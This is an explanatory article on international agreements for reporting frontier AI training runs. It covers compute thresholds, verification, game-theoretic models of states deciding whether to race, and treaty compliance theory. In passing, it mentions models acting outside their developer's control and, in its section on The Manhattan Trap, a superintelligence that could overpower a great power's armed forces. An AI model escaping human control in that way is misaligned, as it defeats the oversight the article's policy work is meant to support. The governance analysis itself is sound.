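# International agreements on reporting frontier AI training runs, and why states would join them

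## What would states report, and what would an international agreement add?

Frontier AI training runs are the computations that produce the most capable AI models. An international agreement on reporting them would require governments to tell one another, or a common body, about the largest runs on their territory. Researchers have proposed several AI treaties since 2023, most of which would go further by regulating or capping large runs. As of early December 2026, no agreement on reporting is in force. The closest equivalents are domestic rules in a few jurisdictions, under which companies report to a regulator.

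### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. It usually has two stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to maths problems.

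Pre-training once took nearly all the computing power, or compute, needed to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimated that one important post-training step for Meta's Llama 3 405B model used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, put roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use a model. A duty to report only pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

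A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so a model that qualifies one year may no longer qualify a year later.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare total compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

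To get the total, Erben and colleagues multiply four quantities: the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run, and utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, working for 100 days at 40% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

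These inputs are realistic. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format most common in training, and xAI had 100,000 of them in one installation by July 2024. Leading runs usually last two to four months. Utilisation is the least certain input. It typically falls between 20% and 60%, and the same cluster would perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the low end of that range and 5.2 × 10²⁶ at the high end. Meta used 16,384 H100s and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, a ninth of the total in the worked example. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*.

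Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data, by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active at each step and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Any reported figure would therefore be an estimate with a margin of error. The European Commission already accepts errors of up to 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

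A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵, and a United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. The cluster in the example would pass the EU threshold in just under three days and the American one in 29 days. Compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before a run begins, outsiders can check it to some extent without seeing the model, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. The link between compute and capability is loose, so Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, not to measure danger. Erben and colleagues want it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

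Proposed international thresholds vary widely. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the literature in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds for oversight as low as 10²¹ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals, lists two with a threshold of 10²⁷, a million times higher. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement about risk, but some exists only because the thresholds trigger different duties. The two proposals with a threshold of 10²⁷ would ban runs above it, and would begin licensing or monitoring at 10²⁵.

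### Four duties

People often run together four things that an AI agreement might demand.

A reporting obligation is a duty to give specified facts about a training run to a specified recipient by a deadline. The facts can be few. For reports to the EU, Erben and colleagues recommend including the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and some basic features of the model's design, which are little more than the inputs to the calculation above. A government that only has to report a run does not need anyone's permission for it to go ahead.

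Verification means having others check that a report is true and that no reportable run was left out. Inspectors can compare a declared figure with the size of the cluster, but to check for a hidden run they first have to find the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for checks that hold up against a state determined to conceal a breach, while keeping models, data and code confidential.

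A limit forbids runs above a certain size or requires approval for them. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a strict threshold that no run may exceed and a lower, monitored threshold above which inspectors must approve each run. *How to Catch a GPU* includes a proposal to ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have ruled out Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model trained with nearly 40 times that much compute.

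Incident notification is a warning after something has gone wrong, such as a model acting outside its developer's control. It differs from reporting training runs, because a state could promptly warn others of every accident without disclosing any training runs. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EU law also separates reporting from incident notification, with one duty to notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold and another to report serious incidents.

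Reporting requires less of a state than verification or limits do. A government collects a few figures from a few companies and passes them on. Verification lets outsiders check those figures, perhaps inside data centres, and every check carries some risk of leaking secrets. Limits require even more, because the state gives up models it could otherwise have had. Reporting still reveals something, since a rival can use the size and date of a run to help estimate when a stronger model will arrive, and a government may not want to give that away. But a government can agree to report without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

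Limits, however, would depend on reporting. If several states agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, each government would need to know the size of the runs on its own territory to keep its promise, and the others would need to learn those sizes to have grounds for believing that it had. In the draft treaty, a common technical body passes on information about declared runs. Without declarations, inspectors would not know which runs to approve.

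A hardware lock would be a partial exception. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions proposals under which the parties would hold keys to each other's AI hardware and could halt development by withholding them. Such a lock might stop an oversized run that its owner had never declared. Finke does not assume that it will exist, and without it a cap depends on declarations and whatever checks accompany them. States could exchange reports for decades without ever agreeing on a cap, but a government that opposes caps may still see reporting as the first step towards one and resist it for that reason.

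### What it means to join

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, while a non-binding one records what governments intend to do. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is binding. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states set out principles on frontiers, security and human rights, is non-binding, but governments and dissidents appealed to it for years afterwards. Governments can also reach looser understandings. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the US Treasury Secretary said in November 2026 that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

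States usually enter a treaty in two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which means it accepts the text and signals that it intends to ratify. It then ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, and so consents to be bound. A country can go decades after signing without ratifying. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999 and the country has never ratified it.

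Scholefield and colleagues point out that many international AI initiatives so far rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not set up an exchange of information about training runs.

Two measures of a treaty's success are participation and compliance. Participation is a state's decision to join an agreement and stay in it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, but whether it has left is disputed because, as Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires. Iraq was a party to the NPT throughout the 1980s but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, so it participated without complying.

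An agreement's depth is how much it changes what states would otherwise do. The NPT is deep for a country with a large nuclear industry and no weapons, because the country has to open its plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke calls this degree of control by an international body unprecedented for its time. The treaty is shallow for the Holy See, which is a party but has no nuclear plants.

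Depth matters because a treaty without it can still look successful when judged by participation and compliance. If a treaty required governments only to forward what companies already publish about their models, nearly every state could sign it and comply fully, but no government would learn anything new.

### What national rules leave out

A country can require its own developers to report what they are training, but it won't learn from those reports what developers abroad are training. The Chinese government gets no information from a US reporting law, and vice versa. The EU's law reaches somewhat further because it also covers foreign companies that bring their models to the European market, but it may not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use or builds for a foreign government.

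The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes policymakers as having limited knowledge of how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, particularly those that companies use only internally. A government without this knowledge has to guess at its rivals' progress from public releases, chip purchases and intelligence. If it overestimates their progress, it may rush its own developers needlessly.

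Scholefield and colleagues collect three arguments for going beyond domestic regulation. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require several governments to cooperate. Harm from AI crosses borders. And states that compete without coordination may neglect safety to keep up. Reporting is most relevant to the third argument, because competitive pressure depends partly on what each side believes the other is doing. But reporting would not remove that pressure, and could well increase it if a state truthfully reported that it had just begun a run ten times larger than its rival's.

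An agreement would also add a common measure of compute. If one state counts post-training and another leaves it out, or if they estimate compute by different methods, two reports of 10²⁶ FLOP can describe runs of quite different sizes. Reporting would also become a commitment to other states. President Biden introduced the American reporting threshold by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government can leave a treaty too, but withdrawal clauses usually contain a notice period, which gives the other parties time to adjust.

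Whether governments would accept such a commitment depends first on why states join binding regimes. They may join because a regime makes the rules and other states' conduct more predictable, or they may join only if someone will punish violations. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material consequences for breaking an AI treaty and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If these incentives are too weak to make them comply, a well-drafted reporting rule will not help much.

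States would next have to decide which training runs the reporting duty covers, who receives the reports and when, and how others can check the reports without learning secrets. It is also unclear whether fixed rules can stay useful while AI changes this fast. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations if they had written their study of thresholds a year earlier, and negotiating a treaty can easily take longer than a year.

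## What does a state gain when other states' conduct becomes predictable?

A government that receives reports on foreign training runs can better predict what its rivals will do. That may be reason enough to join an agreement, even one that has no penalties. When states cannot see what a rival is doing, they become fearful and prepare for the worst. Credible information about the rival makes it safer to hold back. A state that would prefer to hold back therefore gains from joining, because it receives the other parties' reports and can reassure them with its own.

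All four steps concern predictability of conduct, which is how well a state can foresee what other states will do. Predictability of rules is how well a state can foresee what the agreement will later require of it, such as whether it will have to report runs of 10²⁵ FLOP five years from now. An agreement can provide one without the other. If a treaty fixed its reporting threshold permanently, the parties would know what they had to report, but better training methods might let a rival build a dangerous model below the threshold without reporting it. If a treaty body could demand any information at any time, states would see more of each other's conduct but know less about their own future duties.

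### Why states prepare for the worst

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to make and enforce law. It uses an illustration from Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can trap a stag together, the outcome they all prefer. But if one man runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions will chase a rabbit himself. He may fear that they have misunderstood the plan or will lose their self-control, or he may suspect that they doubt him. States also have reason to doubt each other because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

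States also alarm one another without meaning to, because the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. A large training run could have a similar effect. A government might start one only to avoid falling behind, but its rival would see a new danger and might order a larger run.

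Fear can even stop a state from considering the peaceful outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it did not consider that neither might build. It recommended building, since Britain would be much worse off if only Russia had a railway, and would merely have wasted money if both had one.

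*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a costlier case. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how fast Soviet factories were producing missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance explains the start of the build-up better than its final size.

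Better information might have prevented some of this, but only if it was credible. Khrushchev's boast was also a message about Soviet capability, and it made matters worse. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) compares the problem to the used-car market, where a buyer who suspects that the seller knows more about the car may refuse a deal that would have benefited both. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a large run may likewise refuse a pact on training. Keohane argues that international regimes cannot enforce their rules centrally, and that they are valuable largely because they give members information and stable expectations about how the others will behave. He does not treat information as sufficient, though. Under the trade rules he discusses, a breach also justifies retaliation.

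Jervis claims more narrowly that if each side is ready to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of coming dangers. It cannot reveal what the other side will want in ten years. Governments have sometimes given up some secrecy to see more of one another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

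### When a report changes the choice

A simple game makes the third step precise. Two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain or rush their next large training run. A state that restrains waits until its developers have finished their safety tests, while a state that rushes starts the run immediately. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

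| | B restrains | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is Rousseau's stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma. Both states like mutual restraint best, but each would rather rush than be the only one to restrain. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will restrain. A can then expect these payoffs:

- if it restrains: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p
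- if it rushes: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good for A as rushing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means when p is at least 2/3. If A initially estimates p at 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and rushing 2.5, so A rushes. If a report from B then raises the estimate to 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and rushing 2.8, so A chooses restraint without anyone having threatened it.

The report has to be hard to fake, however, because B has a reason to lie. If B intends to rush, it gets 3 when A restrains and only 2 when A also rushes, so it wants A to believe that B is restraining. Suppose that a restraining state always reports truthfully that it has no large run under way, and that a rushing state can file the same report without being caught one time in four. Out of 200 states, half of them restraining, A would receive 100 true reports and 25 undetected false ones, so the probability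 that a report is true would be 100/125, or 0.8. If half of the rushing states could cheat undetected, the probability would fall to 2/3, the point at which A is indifferent between restraining and rushing. If all of them could, A's estimate would stay at 0.5. Checks can therefore miss many false reports and still give A reason to restrain, as long as they catch more than half.

A report can also help by arriving early. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that a state which can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Suppose early notice of B's run gives A time to respond, so that restraining while B rushes is worth 1 to A instead of 0. A then does better by restraining if the probability that B will restrain is above 1/2, rather than 2/3. If being left behind would be a disaster worth −6, that threshold rises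 to 8/9, and a report that raises A's estimate of the probability to 0.8 is no longer enough. Jervis gives the example of a starving hunter, who will take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

### When information alone does not help

The result changes if a state that rushes alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it expects a lasting military or commercial lead. Restraint is still worth 4p, but rushing is now worth 5p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would be worth at least as much as rushing only if p were at least 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint will still rush, because it gets 5 by rushing and 4 by restraining. A state that is certain its rival will rush will also rush, because it gets 2 by rushing and 0 by restraining.

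This is the prisoner's dilemma. A state in this position might still join a reporting agreement to learn what its rival is doing, and perhaps to lull that rival, but the reports alone would not make it hold back. If states deal with each other repeatedly, they can respond to a breach later, which makes rushing less attractive. They can also make restraint more rewarding. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the weaker state stays out of a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

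The predictability argument therefore holds only for states that prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead while others hold back. Governments do not publish how they rank these two outcomes.

### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states have this preference even when they would seem most tempted to race. The paper considers a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. It grants two assumptions made by advocates of racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

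Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers for the state that races from these assumptions. Its rivals might attack before it finishes, because a system powerful enough to defeat nuclear deterrence would threaten their existence. It might lose control of a system that, by assumption, can overpower the armed forces of a great power. And if it kept control, the few people in charge would hold so much power at home that democracy might not survive. They conclude that a state would race only if it believed its rival was going to.

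Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for each state if both show restraint and 1 for each if both race. To fit their definition of a trust dilemma, a state that races alone must get 2 and the state left behind 0. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is at least as good as racing when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/9. A state could therefore think its rival was very likely cheating and still do better by showing restraint. This is why they believe that checks could be far from perfect and that an agreement would need little enforcement.

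These payoffs are assumptions, however, and other writers have chosen different ones. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the view that countries should race to build AI that matches the best humans in every cognitive field. In their table for that view, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. They reject the view because they think racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, and they doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else.

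Much of this disagreement is about the probability of disaster. Suppose a state values a successful lone run at 5, mutual restraint at 4 and a disaster at 0. If it puts the probability of disaster at 40%, racing alone is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, less than restraint, and the state is in the first game. At 5%, racing alone is worth 4.75, more than restraint, and the state is in the second. The dividing line is 20%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They rely on their three dangers combined, but a government could accept that all three exist and still put the total probability of disaster below 20%.

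The condition must also hold for both governments. If one puts the probability of disaster at 40% and the other puts it at 5%, the second will rush no matter what it learns about the first, and once the first understands this, it will rush too. Better knowledge of the rival would then cause a race, and racing would be the right choice from each state's point of view.

In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would then build the system. But if credible reports lowered its estimate for China from 20% to 5%, holding back would become the safer choice.

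Greater danger would not necessarily make cooperation easier. Jervis points out that if each side would like to rush alone but considers mutual rushing the worst outcome, they are playing Chicken. A state that is sure its rival will rush then has to give way. A state might therefore gladly report that it had already begun a huge run, to pressure its rival into giving way.

The trust dilemma also fits superintelligence better than it fits the runs a reporting agreement would mostly cover. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A frontier run that produces a profitable commercial model and carries a small chance of catastrophe looks more like the second game. The trust dilemma becomes a better fit as governments start to see the next run as a threat to their own survival.

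### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

So far, more information has either made a state more willing to restrain itself or made no difference, except where it revealed that a rival was set on rushing. Two formal models of technology races give reason to expect worse effects.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the losing team's enmity to each loser, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

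They compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
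| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because no team can tell whether a gamble would help it. But states already know how good their own developers are, and no treaty could change that. Exchanging reports would move them from the second situation, where each knows only its own capability, towards the third, where each also knows the others'. This move raises the risk by nine percentage points in the first row but lowers it by fourteen in the third row, where the teams are less hostile.

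When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. As μ grows, a close contest becomes more likely than one in which every team is weak, so public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

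Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this for two states by adding luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when m is 1, and 88% of the time when m is 10. They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology extends a known approach.

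In most of the cases Emery-Xu and colleagues examine, a more decisive race is more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to change the winner. States that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less, while states that discover a narrow one drop their precautions. In their plotted example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m, which measures how decisive the race is, reaches 6, and more dangerous above that. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

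The paper matches its model to four historical cases. In the missile race, ignorance about a rival thought to be far ahead had a dangerous result. The space race shows the danger of a narrow gap that everyone can see. The United States had given its satellite programme little priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

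These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues selected one for each combination of information and gap, and each has other possible explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, may have lacked the means to race. A wide gap also does not always have a calming effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowered the risk between mildly hostile states but raised it between bitter enemies.

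Both models assume a prize for finishing first. If several countries can reach similar capabilities within a few months of each other and none can use its head start to dominate the rest, a narrow lead is worth little and they have less reason to cut corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about domination would weaken both this objection and the case for racing. But a government that believes the race is winner-takes-all will still behave as the models predict.

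### Reporting conduct without reporting progress

In both models, "information" means knowledge of capability. The states cannot make agreements with each other, and each decides how careful to be without seeing how careful its rival is. The predictability argument is about this missing knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, because each state can then make its conduct depend on the other's.

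In the one-shot games, news that a rival is restraining raises p, but news that it is just behind can also change the payoffs, because a little haste now looks likely to decide the winner. Rushing alone might then seem worth 5 instead of 3, which would move the state from a game in which reports help to one in which they do not.

A report on a training run can easily reveal both a state's conduct and its position in the race. If two governments report runs of 2.8 × 10²⁶ and 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each learns that the other is working at the frontier and that they are almost level. If they report only that their runs fall between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, one run could be nearly ten times the size of the other, so neither government can tell how close the race is. They could reveal less still by stating that no run above 10²⁷ FLOP is under way, or that developers completed an agreed set of safety tests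 before a run began. Such statements describe conduct without giving the exact compute figures, test scores, training methods or expected completion dates that help a rival measure the gap.

Emery-Xu and colleagues would recommend fuller disclosure while a race is still indecisive, since states that learn they are far apart tend to relax. It is uncertain whether the race to build frontier AI is indecisive. Developers often improve their models by scaling up known methods, which suggests the race is highly decisive, but it is unclear whether a small lead wins anything permanent. Governments may also change their minds about this while a treaty is in force. A report limited to conduct gives up some of the calming effect of revealing a wide gap, but it is less likely to set off a sprint if the gap is narrow.

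A state that reports crossing 10²⁷ FLOP reveals that it has reached that scale, and a rival that has not reached it learns that it is behind. Withholding this information would also remove the early warning that makes restraint less risky for the rival. An exact compute figure matters most for models that developers keep for internal use. Once a company has released a model, foreign governments can test it themselves, so the figure adds little to what they know about its capability. For an unreleased model, the figure could be the first sign that the race is close.

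## Is predictability enough, or does participation depend on enforcement?

Some states would gain more by rushing ahead alone than by joining their rivals in restraint, so they will not hold back just because a report shows that a rival is doing so. They need another reason to keep their promises, and scholars of international law and politics have debated since the early 1990s what that reason usually is. *Paths to Compliance* (2003) sorts these scholars into two camps. Management theorists think that most states mean to comply and mainly need clear rules and practical help. Enforcement theorists think that states keep burdensome promises only when breaking them would hurt them more.

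Whether predictability is enough seems to depend on how much an agreement demands. States readily join agreements that demand little, and mostly keep them without any threat of punishment. Agreements that demand more have usually needed some way to penalize states that break them or stay out.

### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made the classic case for management. Their working assumption is that states tend to comply with treaties. They admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, because a count would have to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes therefore give reasons why their assumption is plausible. States need not join treaties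 that go against their interests. Officials have little time to weigh the pros and cons of every rule again, so they usually follow the one in force. And anyone who proposes an outright breach has to win over colleagues who regard the treaty as law.

During the Cold War, American defence officials repeatedly told Congress that arms treaties with the Soviet Union gave them the stable expectations they needed for planning. This testimony is direct evidence that governments value being able to predict a rival's conduct, although officials defending a treaty before senators have reason to play up its benefits.

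Most states may mean to comply and still commit breaches, which Chayes and Chayes blame on unclear rules, weak capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a society. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union placed some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which arguably complied. The United States did not react, and some observers think this encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. An AI agreement could be similarly unclear about whether a training run that a developer pauses and resumes with new data counts as one run or two.

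The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that countries may fail to report because they lack the capacity. It required members to report their annual consumption of these chemicals, but four years later only about half had fully done so. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help. The members and the treaty's secretariat worked hard to improve reporting, with some success.

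States have a poor record of filing the reports that treaties require. Chayes and Chayes explain that other governments often excuse a missing report as a technical lapse, because reporting is not central to the bargain. That excuse would be weaker in an agreement whose whole purpose was reporting.

When a state seems to be cheating, Chayes and Chayes recommend persuasion. The other parties ask it for an explanation and deal with each genuine difficulty, until the state has to either comply or openly refuse. They think this worked with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union first claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. However, the United States had also linked the issue to progress on future arms agreements, so the Soviet Union had more than embarrassment to lose. Some of their other examples involve plainer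 threats. Japan agreed to a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes therefore accept that pressure can work, but expect it to be necessary only in a few flagrant cases.

### Treaties that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and punishment rare, but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. States choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid promises that some party would be tempted to break, so compliance can be high even with little enforcement.

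In their model, two states would each set tariffs at 100% without a treaty. As they agree on deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose the states discount the future at 5% per period. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% then survives if the victim of a breach suspends cooperation for two periods. Longer suspensions support deeper cuts, but even if a single breach ended cooperation permanently, the states could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

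History gives this argument some support. SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40% by 1985, and its limits fitted the weapons programmes that both sides already had. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their commitments deepened. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members approved sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT in 1995, allows retaliation unless all members object.

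Governments have also cheated deliberately on demanding treaties. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. It let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but both weighed close to 36,000. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Vague treaty language cannot explain why a navy would understate the weight of its ships, though the treaty was vague about what counted as a naval base. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to some that it knew about or suspected.

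Two agreements from the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with this argument. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons in Europe, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40%, yet neither specified penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that these cuts may have been less deep than they look. That may be right, but nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so every estimate of depth is open to the same doubt. States may also expect punishment even when a treaty does not mention it. Dai, a political scientist who studies how treaty bodies gather information, reads Downs and colleagues as showing that such expectations helped some US-Soviet arms agreements to hold.

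Both camps cite the successful control of oil pollution from tankers as evidence for their view. Between 1954 and 1978, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge on a voyage. Nobody could easily measure discharges at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began to require new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which kept it from mixing with oil. Compliance was close to 100%, even though the tanks were expensive.

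Chayes and Chayes attribute the improvement to a rule that shipping authorities could monitor easily. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. We can't tell from this case whether monitoring or penalties mattered more, because the new rule made violations visible and punishable at the same time. The two are hard to separate because no penalty could have deterred a captain as long as nobody could tell which ship had discharged the oil.

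### Why quick detection matters

Repeating the earlier game shows how information and punishment work together. The two states now choose every three months whether to rush or show restraint. Each quarter, a state still gets 4 if both show restraint, 2 if both rush, and 5 if it rushes alone. These payoffs made rushing the better choice when the states chose only once.

Suppose that each state now restrains until it detects a breach and then rushes for ever. A breach stays hidden for k quarters. Let d be the weight that a government puts on the next quarter compared with this one, so that d = 0.9 means it values a payoff 10% less if it has to wait a quarter for it. The two courses are worth:

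- restraint for ever: 4 / (1 − d)
- cheating: 5 × (1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + 2 × d^k / (1 − d)

A state that cheats gets 5 in each quarter before its rival finds out and 2 in each quarter afterwards, while a state that shows restraint gets 4 in every quarter. If d is the quarterly discount factor and k is the number of quarters before the rival finds out, restraint yields a total of 4/(1 − d) and cheating yields (5 − 3d^k)/(1 − d). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when d^k is at least 1/3.

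A deeper agreement raises the payoff for cheating because it requires states to give up something more valuable. Under such an agreement, rushing alone might be worth 8 instead of 5, and d^k would have to be at least 2/3. The table gives the smallest value of d at which restraint holds.

| Time until the rival detects a breach | Rushing alone is worth 5 | Rushing alone is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (k = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
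| 6 months (k = 2) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 9 months (k = 3) | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 1 year (k = 4) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 2 years (k = 8) | 0.87 | 0.95 |

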